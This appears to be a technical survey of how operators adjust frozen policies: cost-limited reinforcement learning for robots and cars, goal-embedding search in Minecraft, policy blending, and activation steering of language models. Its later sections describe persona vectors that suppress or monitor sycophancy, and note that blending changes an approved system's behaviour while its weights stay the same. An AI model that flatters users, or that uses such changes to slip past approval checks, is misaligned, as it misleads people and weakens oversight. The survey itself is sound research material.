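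A small network learned to imitate 30 minutes of human driving from Waymo's recordings and was then frozen. A second network trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a penalty for assigning low probability to actions to which the imitator assigns high probability. The imitator drives poorly on its own, but the penalty makes the second network drive more like a human while self-play teaches it to avoid crashes. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

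In 10,000 new scenes, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, the car caused a collision in 0.7% of runs, compared with 2.1% with self-play alone. It also drove at a more human pace, finishing a scene in 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. In the videos, it keeps more distance, gives way at junctions and cuts in less.

But the car left the road more often, in 1.4% of runs compared with 0.6%, so the overall success rate stayed at about 97%. In the 200 hardest scenes, the human-trained cars still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs. Recorded vehicles can't react to the car, so this is only a rough test of whether it could share a road with people. Cornelisse and colleagues didn't test whether the cars obeyed stop signs.

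The approach doesn't depend on using so little data. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) guided self-play with a much larger model of human driving. Applied Intuition's page for the paper lists it as a 2026 publication at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference.

Wei and colleagues also tried a version of SPICED on their already trained network. It raised the score in ordinary scenes from 66.8 to 69.9, compared with 75.9 for CounterPlay, but made almost no difference in difficult scenes. Human data may help less once a network's behavior is established, though their adaptation also differed from the original SPICED in other ways.

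### Which remedy for which fault

These studies contain four kinds of fault, and the right remedy depends on the kind.

| Fault | Example | Changing the setting | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trade-off | Waiting for a gap until time runs out | Helped, with more at-fault collisions | CounterPlay repaired 45.9% of timeouts |
| Missing objective | Driving through a stop sign at an empty junction | Fault remained at the strictest setting | Not tested for stop signs; human data made driving more considerate |
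| Badly specified objective | Passing a red light through the oncoming lane | Fault remained at the strictest setting | Proposed but not tested |
| Missing skill | Stopping halfway through a tight turn | Only one setting tested | Not tested for turns; more self-play repaired 30% of at-fault collisions in Wei and colleagues' test |

An operator can recognise a wrong trade-off by changing the setting and watching whether one kind of failure replaces another. Sisask and colleagues' test of hiding the stop line is more informative for a missing objective, because a network that does not respond to the line has no stop-sign behaviour for any weight to strengthen. A badly specified objective is harder to notice because the training score can look excellent. Sisask and colleagues found the detour around the red light by watching recordings.

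None of these studies tested an outside rule, such as a filter on the car's actions. A filter could make the car stop at every stop sign on the map and forbid it from entering a junction on red from any lane. Both rules are easy to state and don't depend on the reward. Yielding is harder to enforce, because the filter would have to be able to tell whether a car has yielded. A filter is also a poor remedy for hesitation, since it would have to make the car enter a gap that the policy had rejected.

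A filter can stop the car before it attempts something the policy can't do, but it can't add the missing skill. Sisask and colleagues suspect that their policy stops in CARLA's tight turns because it was never trained on CARLA's maps. In earlier tests, their cars made no meaningful progress in CARLA at all because they steered too much or too little. They fixed this by varying the strength of the steering and acceleration during training without giving the network the values, so that it learned to correct for cars that respond differently.

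## Safe reinforcement learning with an adjustable cost limit

A high collision weight makes crashes expensive for a driving policy, but it doesn't cap how many there are. The cost weight in Amazon's mood vector has the same weakness. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a budget. The developer chooses a limit d, and training looks for the policy that will

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

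where E means the average over many episodes. If each collision has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.1 allows one collision per ten episodes on average.

Some researchers also feed the cost limit to the network as a conditioning vector, so that an operator can change the limit without retraining, for example when a car leaves an empty motorway for a crowded city. So far they have tested this mainly on simulated robots.

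### A fixed weight doesn't fix the cost

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route through a lobby or a slow one along a service corridor. The fast route earns reward 10 at an average cost of 2, and the slow route earns 6 at a cost of 0.5. With a weight of 1 on cost, the fast route scores 8 and the slow one 5.5, so the robot goes through the lobby.

Then the building gets busier, and the average cost of the fast route doubles to 4. The route now scores 6, which is still more than 5.5, so with the same weight the robot keeps taking it. A limit of 2 would allow the robot to take the fast route on at most three trips in seven.

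To train a policy for one limit, developers commonly let the training program find the weight. It adjusts the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, as it measures the policy's cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + β × (measured cost − d))

Here β is a small step size. The weight λ goes up when the cost is above the limit and down when it is below. In the busier building, λ would climb from 1 to about 1.14, where the two routes tie.

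Adjusting λ has no effect once the developer freezes the network, because λ only affects training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that changing the cost limit d during training can make λ unstable, so developers keep d fixed and retrain the network for each new limit.

### Two designs from 2023

Liu and colleagues' alternative, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), learns only from recorded runs (offline reinforcement learning), so it causes no collisions during training. Besides recent observations and actions, the network takes two numbers as input, the reward it should still earn and the cost it may still incur. A user might request a reward of 80 at a cost of 10. If the first step earns 2 and costs 1, the numbers become 78 and 9.

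During training, the program fills in both numbers from what happened in the rest of the recorded run, and the network learns to predict the next action. This makes it a return-conditioned sequence model, which imitates the actions that led to the requested result.

The countdown gives CDT an advantage over a fixed weight. In the busier building, the remaining allowance would shrink faster than usual, and the network may have learned to take the slow route when little is left. But this works only if something measures the cost during use. The published procedure also lets the allowance fall below zero, which never happens in the recorded runs, so the network's behaviour is least predictable once it has exceeded the cost limit.

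A user can also request a reward that is too high to reach within the cost limit. If the best recorded run with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 75, the network can't be expected to earn 80 at that cost, and it might miss either target. Liu and colleagues therefore add copies of the 75-point run labelled "80 at a cost of 10", which train the network to fall short on reward rather than exceed the cost limit.

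Without these copies, the policy exceeded its limit on all five robot tasks, by 54% on average. The copies kept it within the limit on every task and lowered its reward slightly, from 85.0 to 83.0, where 100 is the best recorded run. A policy that simply imitated the safe runs earned 71.0.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used trial and error instead of recordings. Their method, CCPO, gathers experience at only three limits: 20, 40 and 60. It then trains critics that split each prediction into two parts:

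Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

Each critic has two parts. The first, ψ, describes the state and the action, and the second, z, sets how much each feature of that description counts at cost limit d. Because z changes smoothly with d, the critics can estimate reward and cost at limits for which they have no training data, such as 30. For each limit, the algorithm calculates action probabilities that raise the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within d. It trains a single policy π(a|s,d) to reproduce these probabilities across all the limits.

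### Limits inside and outside the training range

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO at 13 cost limits from 10 to 70. The table compares CCPO with a simpler policy that has the limit appended to its observation. Excess cost is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, averaged over the limits not used in training.

| Task | CCPO: excess cost | CCPO: reward | Limit appended: excess cost | Limit appended: reward |
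|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 699 | 6.29 | 767 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 402 | 12.74 | 331 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 626 | 14.97 | 699 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 456 | 9.96 | 355 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 660 | 7.76 | 626 |

CCPO exceeds its cost limits, which range from 10 to 70, by a relatively small amount. Its reward was about a tenth lower than the simpler policy's on two tasks and higher on the other three.

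The averages don't show how often CCPO broke a limit. They also combine six new limits between 20 and 60 with four outside that range, where Yao and colleagues' theoretical bound on the excess doesn't apply. The Ball-Circle figures are slightly inconsistent too. An average excess of 0.83 over the ten new limits totals 8.3, but the reported average of 0.59 over all 13 limits totals only 7.7.

Liu and colleagues found that CDT's actual cost followed the requested cost within the range of the recordings. When they requested more than the highest recorded cost, the actual cost levelled off below the request. Such a request is a fairly easy test, because a policy that ignores the extra allowance still stays within the limit. Staying within a limit below the lowest recorded cost would be harder.

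*CORMA*, a preprint by Ni, You and colleagues (2026), provides a clearer comparison. Its simulated robots must respect three limits at once: one on collisions or leaving the permitted area, one on moving too fast and one on moving too slowly. The researchers extended CDT to take all three limits as input, then tested it on combinations that occur in the recordings and on new combinations up to 5% away from those. The table gives each cost as a multiple of the limit, for whichever of the three the robot broke by the most.

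| Extended CDT | Limits in the recordings | New limits, up to 5% away |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, Ball-Circle | 1.62 | 2.15 |
| Average cost, Drone-Circle | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| Tests within all three limits | 1 of 15 | 0 of 9 |

The policy was already unsafe at familiar limits, and small changes to the limits made it much less safe. Tighter limits explain only part of the increase. By Ni and colleagues' measure, a 5% difference can tighten any single limit by at most 8.7%. That would raise the drone's worst result at familiar limits from 1.50 to 1.64, well below the observed 2.14, so the policy itself must have behaved less safely. Its reward at the new limits still averaged 85.2 out of 100, so an operator who watched only task performance would not have noticed the problem.

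Ni and colleagues' own method, CORMA, stayed within all three limits in 11 of the 15 tests at familiar limits, and exceeded one limit by 1% to 9% in the other four. Its average reward was no lower than the extended CDT's (79.9 against 78.4). On the drone task, they report that it also stayed within all three limits for new combinations up to 15% away from the familiar ones.

CORMA's main change is to request a realistic reward. CDT's users typically request the highest reward in the recordings, which may be out of reach at the chosen limit. For each limit, CORMA has a small network that predicts the attainable reward, with a margin of uncertainty. Another network weights these predictions. If one prediction is 80 ± 10 and another is 60 ± 5, the request is centred on 64 even with equal weights, because the more certain prediction still counts for more. This is above the second network's prediction,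 so the method reduces the conflict between the requested reward and the limits but doesn't remove it. Without this step, the same kind of action network broke at least one of the new limits on seven of nine tasks.

The claims for CORMA deserve some caution because the summary table gives its average cost on Car-Circle as 0.97 of the limit, while the five detailed results average 1.00.

### Why a requested cost is not a promised cost

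Even a policy that meets its cost limit perfectly does so only on average. An agent that mixes routes A and B from the weighted-sum example can meet a limit of 0.8 even though three in four of its trips exceed that limit, with a cost of 1.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any limit above zero permits some violations, and that where a violation means an accident, the limit should be zero. Because cost can't be negative, an average of zero means that no trip has any cost. But strict limits can make a task nearly impossible, and a limit that is reasonable for one task can be too strict for another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), simulated walking robots earned high rewards under a limit of 20, while robots that had to push objects or press buttons earned almost nothing with any method tested.

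Return-conditioned policies have an additional problem, which is that they can mistake luck for skill. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the ideal policy of this kind as

π(a|s) = (how often the recordings take a) × P(requested result | s, a) / P(requested result | s)

Suppose half the recorded runs take a shortcut that earns a reward of 10. The shortcut has no cost nine times in ten and a cost of 10 otherwise. The other half take a safe road that earns 7 at no cost. A user requests a reward of 10 at zero cost. Only the shortcut runs with no cost match, so the formula gives the shortcut a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.45 = 1. The policy always takes it, and the average cost is 1 instead of the requested 0. Liu and colleagues filter out rare lucky runs, but these runs aren't rare, because the shortcut avoids the cost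 nine times in ten.

Bai and colleagues also analyse what happens when luck plays little part. Their bound on how far the result can miss the request is proportional to

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out unpredictably, H is the number of steps, and α is the share of recorded runs that match the request. If one run in ten matches, the middle factor is 12. If one in a thousand matches, it is 1,002, so the bound is about 84 times looser. An operator who requests an unusually high reward at an unusually low cost is asking for exactly the kind of run that the recordings are likely to lack.

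As printed, the cost inequality limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost. Safety depends on how far the actual cost can rise above it. Bai and colleagues interpret the result as limiting the difference in both directions.

Ni and colleagues tested the extreme case by deleting every recorded run that met all the limits at once, so the policies had to combine safe parts of different runs. The extended CDT stayed within its limits on one of 12 tasks, with an average cost of 1.52 times the limit. CORMA stayed within them on all 12, with an average cost of 0.97 times the limit and the same average reward. On the three-limit version of Car-Circle, however, its caution reduced reward from 70.7 to 64.2. A policy can therefore stay within its limits without learning from a complete safe example, at least in small simulated worlds where the remaining runs contain useful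 parts.

### One policy for many limits

An operator can measure some of these errors and correct for them. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) leave a trained CDT policy unchanged and adjust only its two input numbers. If a request for a cost of 20 produces 30, the operator may get 20 by requesting less.

The search starts from a cautious request that the operator already knows to be safe:

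1. The agent runs with that request, and the program records the actual reward and cost.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the results of nearby requests, with a margin of uncertainty for each.
3. The program tries only requests whose cost should stay within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate.
4. Once it has explored the safe requests, it looks among them for the one that earns the most reward.

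With a cost limit of 20, CDT with the usual requests exceeded the limit on two of nine tasks, by 123% and 12%. With tuned requests, it stayed within the limit on all nine. Tuning reduced the reward by about 13% on the task with the worst violation. On another task, Hopper-Velocity, the usual request had made the policy too cautious, and tuning raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83 while keeping the policy within the limit.

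Wachi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every request the program tries keeps the average cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the starting request is safe, that cost changes smoothly with the request and that the statistical model is accurate. They acknowledge that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice. The calibration is also specific to the environment where the operator performed it, so a busier building would require a new search.

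The main benefit of all these methods is that one network can serve many limits. Training a separate policy for each limit takes more computing, and an operator who needs an intermediate limit can't safely average the actions of two policies. When Yao and colleagues blended policies trained at six limits, the results exceeded the requested limit by an average of 12.5 across four tasks, compared with 0.7 for CCPO, which had gathered experience at three limits. On Ant-Run, though, blending policies trained at the same three limits as CCPO almost eliminated the excess at new limits (0.03, against 3.25 for CCPO), but earned about 8% less reward.

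*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes CAPS, a compromise between the two approaches. CAPS trains several policies with shared layers, ranging from one that maximises reward to one that minimises cost, and switches between them to suit the current limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares CAPS with CDT on four tasks. CDT exceeded the limit on three, while CAPS's average cost over the tests stayed within it on all four.

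The safer results came with much lower rewards on the two button-pressing tasks, where CAPS earned 0.04 and 0.12 and CDT earned 0.53 and 0.46. On the second task, CAPS's cost averaged 0.96 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.35, so some individual results must have been far above the limit. An operator who can't accept such results needs an action filter as well as a limit.

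## Goals chosen after training: searching for a setting and blending with a frozen policy

In the earlier cases, the developers decided before training which numbers the network would read and what they would mean. An operator may later want something that nobody planned for. If the frozen policy reads a general description of its goal, the operator can search for a description that works better. If the policy doesn't read a goal, the operator can train a second network on the new goal and blend that network's actions with those of the frozen policy.

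### Searching for a better goal

Some policies convert an instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network uses as its goal. Two such policies, GROOT and STEVE-1, play the block-building game Minecraft. GROOT takes a video of someone playing as its instruction, and STEVE-1 takes text. The embedding g is a conditioning vector, and the policy π(a|s,g) chooses an action a based on g and the agent's observation s. But an instruction that looks clear to a person can produce an embedding that makes the policy perform badly.

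Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, keep the weights frozen and adjust the embedding, which has 512 numbers:

1. They encode an ordinary instruction to get a starting embedding, g₀.
2. They run the frozen policy with g₀ many times and keep the 180 best and 180 worst runs. People can do the ranking, but nearly all the tests used the game's own reward.
3. They pair good runs with bad ones and adjust g to make the good runs more likely and the bad runs less likely.
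4. They repeat the process from the new embedding, for up to three rounds.

The loss for each pair in step 3 is

loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

Δ = log( p(good|g) / p(good|g₀) ) − log( p(bad|g) / p(bad|g₀) )

Here p(good|g) is the probability that the policy takes all the actions of the good run given g, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is 0.6. At the start g equals g₀, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If a new embedding makes the good run twice as likely and the bad run half as likely, Δ is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.36. The game's randomness cancels out of both ratios because g affects only the agent's actions, so the method needs no model of the game.

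The bad runs are essential. In mining obsidian, training the embedding to imitate only the good runs cut GROOT's success rate from 42.0% to 18.2%, whereas training it with both good and bad runs raised the rate to 57.2%.

### Results in familiar and unfamiliar worlds

Over 17 tasks, tuning the embedding improved GROOT's results by 72.0% on average and STEVE-1's by 81.6%. These averages overstate the typical gain. GROOT's median improvement was only 34%, and its average was raised by one task where the success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a 517% improvement. STEVE-1's average leaves out two tasks that it never completed, before or after tuning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a policy that succeeds at least occasionally, because otherwise there are no good runs to learn from.

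They also compared the method with fine-tuning all 86 million weights of GROOT on the same preferences. To create the unfamiliar conditions, they kept the task the same but changed details such as the landscape, the starting position or the tool in the agent's hand. The table gives success rates for two of the six tasks.

| Task and conditions | Original | Fine-tuned weights | Tuned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
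| Obsidian, familiar | 42.0% | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| Obsidian, unfamiliar | 4.2% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Pumpkin, familiar | 48.3% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Pumpkin, unfamiliar | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |

In familiar conditions, fine-tuning did better on three of the six tasks, the tuned embedding on two, and they tied on one. In unfamiliar conditions, the embedding did better on all six, and Zhao and colleagues report an average margin of 13.4%. They explain that fine-tuning can memorise details of the training worlds, while the embedding has only 512 numbers and can store little of that detail.

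Most of the individual gaps are small enough to be chance, although six wins out of six are harder to attribute to chance. The embeddings had less of an advantage over other kinds of fine-tuning. A single network fine-tuned on all six tasks beat them on three tasks in unfamiliar conditions, and LoRA, which trains about 393,000 extra weights, beat them on two, including obsidian (10.6% against 8.2%). Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always generalise worse than a tuned embedding, but the embedding is much smaller and leaves the original network unchanged for other tasks.

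*Preference Goal Tuning* is a peer-reviewed paper that appeared at ICML in 2026. Nearly all of its evidence comes from Minecraft. In a smaller test on a robot-arm benchmark, tuning the word embeddings that a frozen policy reads worked about as well as another preference-based training method.

### 512 numbers without names

A tester can raise the weight on collisions and check that collisions become rarer, but there is no equivalent check for a single number in a GROOT embedding, because none of the numbers stands for speed or caution. The search changes all 512 of them together. An operator who likes a tuned embedding but wants slightly more careful behaviour would have to rank new runs by how careful they were and search again.

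Losing the names also makes the admissible range harder to define. An operator can set a sensible minimum for a reward weight on cost, but has no obvious reason to allow 0.4 in some position of an embedding and forbid 0.6. A grid with four levels for each of 512 numbers would have about 10³⁰⁸ settings, too many to test, so the operator has to permit only a short list of tested embeddings.

In their derivation, Zhao and colleagues assume that every embedding produces valid, physically coherent behaviour. They don't test this assumption, and the loss has no explicit penalty for moving far from the starting embedding. The policy was originally trained on embeddings computed from real instructions, so a tuned embedding may be unlike any it has processed before.

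The search also accounts for side effects only if the ranking does. If runs are ranked only by the wood collected, an embedding that makes the agent tear down a village for timber can score as well as one that sends it into the forest. People could mark such runs down, but there is little evidence that human ranking works. In the one test that used it, on climbing a hill, the tuned embedding got a skill rating of 26.0 and the original got 24.8, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9.

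### Blending in a second network

Many frozen policies don't read a goal at all, so there is no embedding to search. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, a preprint from the University of Central Florida, consider an organisation that has approved such a policy, can't retrain it and then wants something different from it. They train a second network that reads the new goal, and multiply its action probabilities by those of the frozen policy:

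π_blend(a|s,g) ∝ π_frozen(a|s)^α × π_new(a|s,g)^(1−α)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This way of combining networks is called a product of experts. An action gets a high probability only if neither network gives it a very low one. At α = 1 the result is the frozen policy, and as α falls the new network gains influence. The frozen network still doesn't read g, but the combined system does, so an operator can change the system's behaviour through g and α.

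The idea is older than this application. *Hierarchical Policy Blending As Optimal Transport* (2022) uses a product of several policies, weighted according to the situation. *CFG-Policy* (2026) applies a similar product to diffusion policies, which build an action from random noise in small steps, and blends the two policies at every step.

In Hossain and colleagues' robot tests, each network outputs a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean and a variance for each joint command. The product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian, with mean

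μ = ( α·μ₀/v₀ + (1−α)·μ₁/v₁ ) / ( α/v₀ + (1−α)/v₁ )

where μ₀ and v₀ are the frozen policy's mean and variance, and μ₁ and v₁ are the new network's. Suppose the frozen policy's mean is 0, the new network's is 2, and α is 0.7. If the variances are equal, the blended mean is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

The variances can matter as much as α. If the new network's variance is nine times the frozen policy's, the blended mean is only 0.09. If it's a ninth, the blended mean is 1.59, even though α favours the frozen policy. The blend therefore gives a new network less weight when its variance is high, but it doesn't discount a network whose output is wrong and has low variance.

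### Few gains and some large losses

Hossain and colleagues trained policies for simulated running and hopping robots by imitating recordings, then froze them. Each new goal was a set of three reward weights, for moving forward, saving effort and staying upright. They tested a speed goal, a balanced goal and an efficiency goal with each of four frozen policies, and ran each of the 12 combinations for 25 episodes.

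The best blend improved the score in four combinations, left it about the same in five and lowered it in three. The improvements ranged from 55 to 144 points. The losses were 291, 878 and 2,030 points, all with the speed goal. Hossain and colleagues think those robots were already close to their top speed.

Even this mixed result depends on choosing the best blend for each combination after seeing the scores. With α fixed at 0.5, the blend scored lower at the new goal than the frozen policy alone in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average score fell from 1,507 to 1,036.

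The results were worse when the frozen policy had learned from recordings that included expert runs. According to the abstract, all nine combinations with these stronger policies got worse at every blend tested. But in the paper's tables, all nine got worse only at α = 0.9, and eight got worse at each of the four lower values. In the best case, the score for a one-legged hopper with the efficiency goal rose from 1,469 to 2,562 points at α = 0.1.

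These tables also measure the robots' original reward rather than the new goal, so a drop could partly reflect the blend doing what the operator asked. But this can't explain the worst failures. A two-legged walker's score with the speed goal dropped from 4,920 points to 78 at α = 0.9 because its episodes ended early, and a robot that stops after a few steps doesn't meet the speed goal either.

### Does the frozen policy set a ceiling?

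Hossain and colleagues conclude that the frozen policy's competence limits what blending can achieve. A policy that is already near its best would gain little from any choice of α, and blending could make it much worse, because a small change in the joint commands can make a robot fall. But α = 1 restores the frozen policy exactly, so the walker's score must rise from 78 at α = 0.9 to 4,920 at α = 1. They didn't test the values in between, which could include useful blends.

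They see the same limit at the other extreme, in two mazes where a frozen policy never reached the exit. None of the blends reached it either, but the new network also failed every time on its own. The test therefore shows only that blending two networks that couldn't solve a maze didn't produce one that could.

Other work suggests that a competent second network can raise the limit on what a blend can do. In *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), researchers kept a walking policy fixed and trained a second network while blending the two networks' actions. Some of the blends got past obstacles, although the fixed policy had trained without any. The second network could learn skills the fixed policy lacked, and it practised as part of the blend. Hossain and colleagues' second network had neither advantage, because it learned separately from the same recordings as the frozen policy.

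Blending can also work when both networks are good at their own part of the task. *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) combines an agent that collects red boxes with one that collects green balls, two goals that didn't conflict. The best combination, which used a weighted average of the two policies rather than a product, matched an agent trained from scratch to collect both.

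### When the second network is bad

The strongest argument for the product is that it limits the damage from a bad second network. Hossain and colleagues tested this with second networks that were untrained, had noise added to their weights or had their training stopped early. The frozen policy alone scored 1,411 on average.

| Second network | On its own | Simple average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
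| Untrained (random weights) | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |
| Noise added to its weights | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Training stopped early | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |

The product did better than the simple average in every case. With random weights, it scored about as well as the frozen policy, because the untrained network had a large variance and so had little influence on the result. With noisy weights, it lost more than half of the frozen policy's score. The noisy network probably still had a fairly small variance, which would give its wrong actions more influence. Hossain and colleagues call the method a "safety layer", but a loss that large means the protection is weak.

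### Choosing a blend without running it

Hossain and colleagues assume that the operator can't collect new experience and so must choose α without trying it on the robot. They suggest limiting the KL divergence between the blend and the frozen policy, then using the smallest α that stays within that limit. They report that this usually comes close to the best choice, but they judged the choices with a critic trained on the recordings, not by running the robots.

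That critic can be badly wrong. For the two-legged walker with the speed goal, it rated the blend at α = 0.5 about 13% better than the frozen policy. In the simulator, even the best blend scored 2,030 points lower than the frozen policy, so an operator who relied on the critic would have made the robot perform much worse.

Some organisations freeze a policy because any change would require a new approval. Blending the policy or giving it a new embedding leaves the approved network's weights the same but changes the robot's actions, so test results for the frozen policy no longer apply to the system in use. An operator who needs new approval for a retrained policy should also need it for a blend and for each new embedding that a search produces.

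### Actions with zero probability

Hossain and colleagues prove that, when the set of actions is finite, blending can't give a nonzero probability to an action that the frozen policy never takes. Suppose the frozen policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the new network gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. At α = 0.5 the products are 0.30, 0.14 and 0, which rescale to 0.68, 0.32 and 0. The third action's probability stays at zero, even though the new network gives it 0.7, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

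This would be a useful guarantee if the frozen policy gave every dangerous action a probability of exactly zero. It would also be a limitation, because a car that never learned to brake hard couldn't gain that ability from a blend. The guarantee would apply only to single actions, so a blend could still combine permitted actions into a dangerous sequence.

Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, because softmax gives every action some probability unless the developer blocks it separately. If the frozen policy takes an action once in a thousand times and the new network takes it 999 times in a thousand, a blend of the two takes it about 6% of the time at α = 0.7 and half the time at α = 0.5.

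A Gaussian policy doesn't rule out any action either, because a bell curve gets very low far from its mean but never reaches zero. In the example with means of 0 and 2, if both networks have a standard deviation of 0.1, the blend at α = 0.7 is centred on 0.6, six standard deviations from the frozen policy's mean. The frozen policy would choose a command that high about once in a billion times, but it is typical for the blend.

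Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantees cover only finite lists of actions, while their robot experiments use Gaussians. In one diagnostic, they measured that 0.12% of a blend's chosen actions had a probability below 0.001 under the frozen policy, compared with 0.19% of the frozen policy's own actions. This suggests that a blend can stay close to the frozen policy in practice, but doesn't guarantee it.

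## Language models: adding a direction to the activations

Blending changes a frozen policy's output without changing its calculation. Researchers can also change a frozen network's calculation partway through, and they have tried this mostly with language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most language models have no numerical input that sets how formal or cautious an answer should be. Researchers therefore look for a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to formality or caution, and shift the numbers along it.

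### Changing the numbers in the middle

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and its layers, one after another, revise these lists, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. The list from the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token.

To steer the model, a program replaces the activation h at some layer with

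h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a list as long as h, and α is a number that sets the strength. The program usually does this for every token the model writes, at one layer or at several. The weights stay the same. Once v is fixed, the operator has a single number to set, α.

The later layers take h as their input, so changing h can change the answer. In this respect steering is better than Amazon's first mood knobs, most of which were never used in the frozen network's calculation. But the language model was not trained to use v, so nothing defines what α = 0.5 should do, and h′ may be a list of numbers that no text would make the model produce.

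### Where the direction comes from

The most common way to find v is to compare two sets of texts, one that contains the concept and one that doesn't. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the steps. A program runs every text through the model and records the activation of the last token at the chosen layer. It then takes the difference between the two averages:

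v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two polite texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2), and two rude ones give (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average (1, 2). The steering vector for politeness is the difference between these averages, (3, 0). If a new text has the activation (2, 5), a strength of 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 5), where the first number is typical of the polite texts. A strength of 10 moves it to (32, 5), far from anything in either set.

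The difference includes everything that separates the two sets. If the polite texts also happened to be longer, v would reflect both length and politeness, and the steered model might write longer text as well as more polite text. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, treat such irrelevant features as noise and filter them out with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They report that the filtered vectors steer better.

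### Too little and too much

With a small α, the answer may change by a word or not at all. With a moderate α, the trait appears and the answer still addresses the question. When α is too large, the model drifts off the subject, repeats itself or produces nonsense.

Whether a push is large depends on the model and the layer, because activations differ in size. *From Stories to Features* (2026) defines α relative to the typical length of the activations at a layer. If that length is 100, then α = 0.25 adds a push of length 25. The researchers tested strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 on 1,035 pairs of opposite features. For each pair, they used 24 prompts that favoured neither side. The vectors steered models from all three families tested.

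Steering a model too strongly can look successful if nobody reads the output. In *Same recipe, different curves*, a small experiment on a personal blog, bamdad steered the model Mistral towards formal writing and measured an effect of 15.6 at one layer, far higher than at any other, but the text was degenerate and repetitive. Moderate steering only slightly lowered the models' scores on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, but at higher strengths both their scores and the quality of their writing collapsed.

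Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found the same pattern in a more practical task, steering the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Steering controlled these properties effectively, but high strengths made the summaries worse. Prompting changed the properties less but preserved quality. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best compromise between control and quality.

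### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method requires only a plain-language description of the trait. An automatic procedure uses this description to obtain activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages.

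A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. Fine-tuning sometimes gives a model an unwanted trait along with the intended skill, and a developer could use a negative α to suppress that trait without further training. The cause of the trait would still be in the weights, so the correction would last only while the vector was being added.

A persona vector can also serve as a monitor, which leaves the activations alone and measures how far they lie along v:

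score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

With the politeness vector (3, 0), the activation (3.5, 5) scores 3.5 and the activation (1, 5) scores 1. A developer could record this score for every answer and inspect answers with unusual scores. Monitoring doesn't change the calculation, so it can't damage the answers, but it can miss a trait that the vector represents badly.

The textbook also describes researchers who built ten persona vectors and combined them by addition. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology, and made one vector for each end of each dimension. One vector per dimension may not be enough, even though α can be negative, because models are often easier to steer in one direction than in the other.

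### Does steering beat a written instruction?

A user who wants a formal answer can ask for one, so steering is worth using only if it does something a prompt can't, or does it more reliably. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025; peer-reviewed, ICML) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model with public weights.

Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well the answer expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A steered model therefore can't score well by mentioning the concept constantly and ignoring the question.

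The table gives the scores for the two models, averaged over the two layers tested in each.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning that edits activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning with extra weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| A direction learned by training (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
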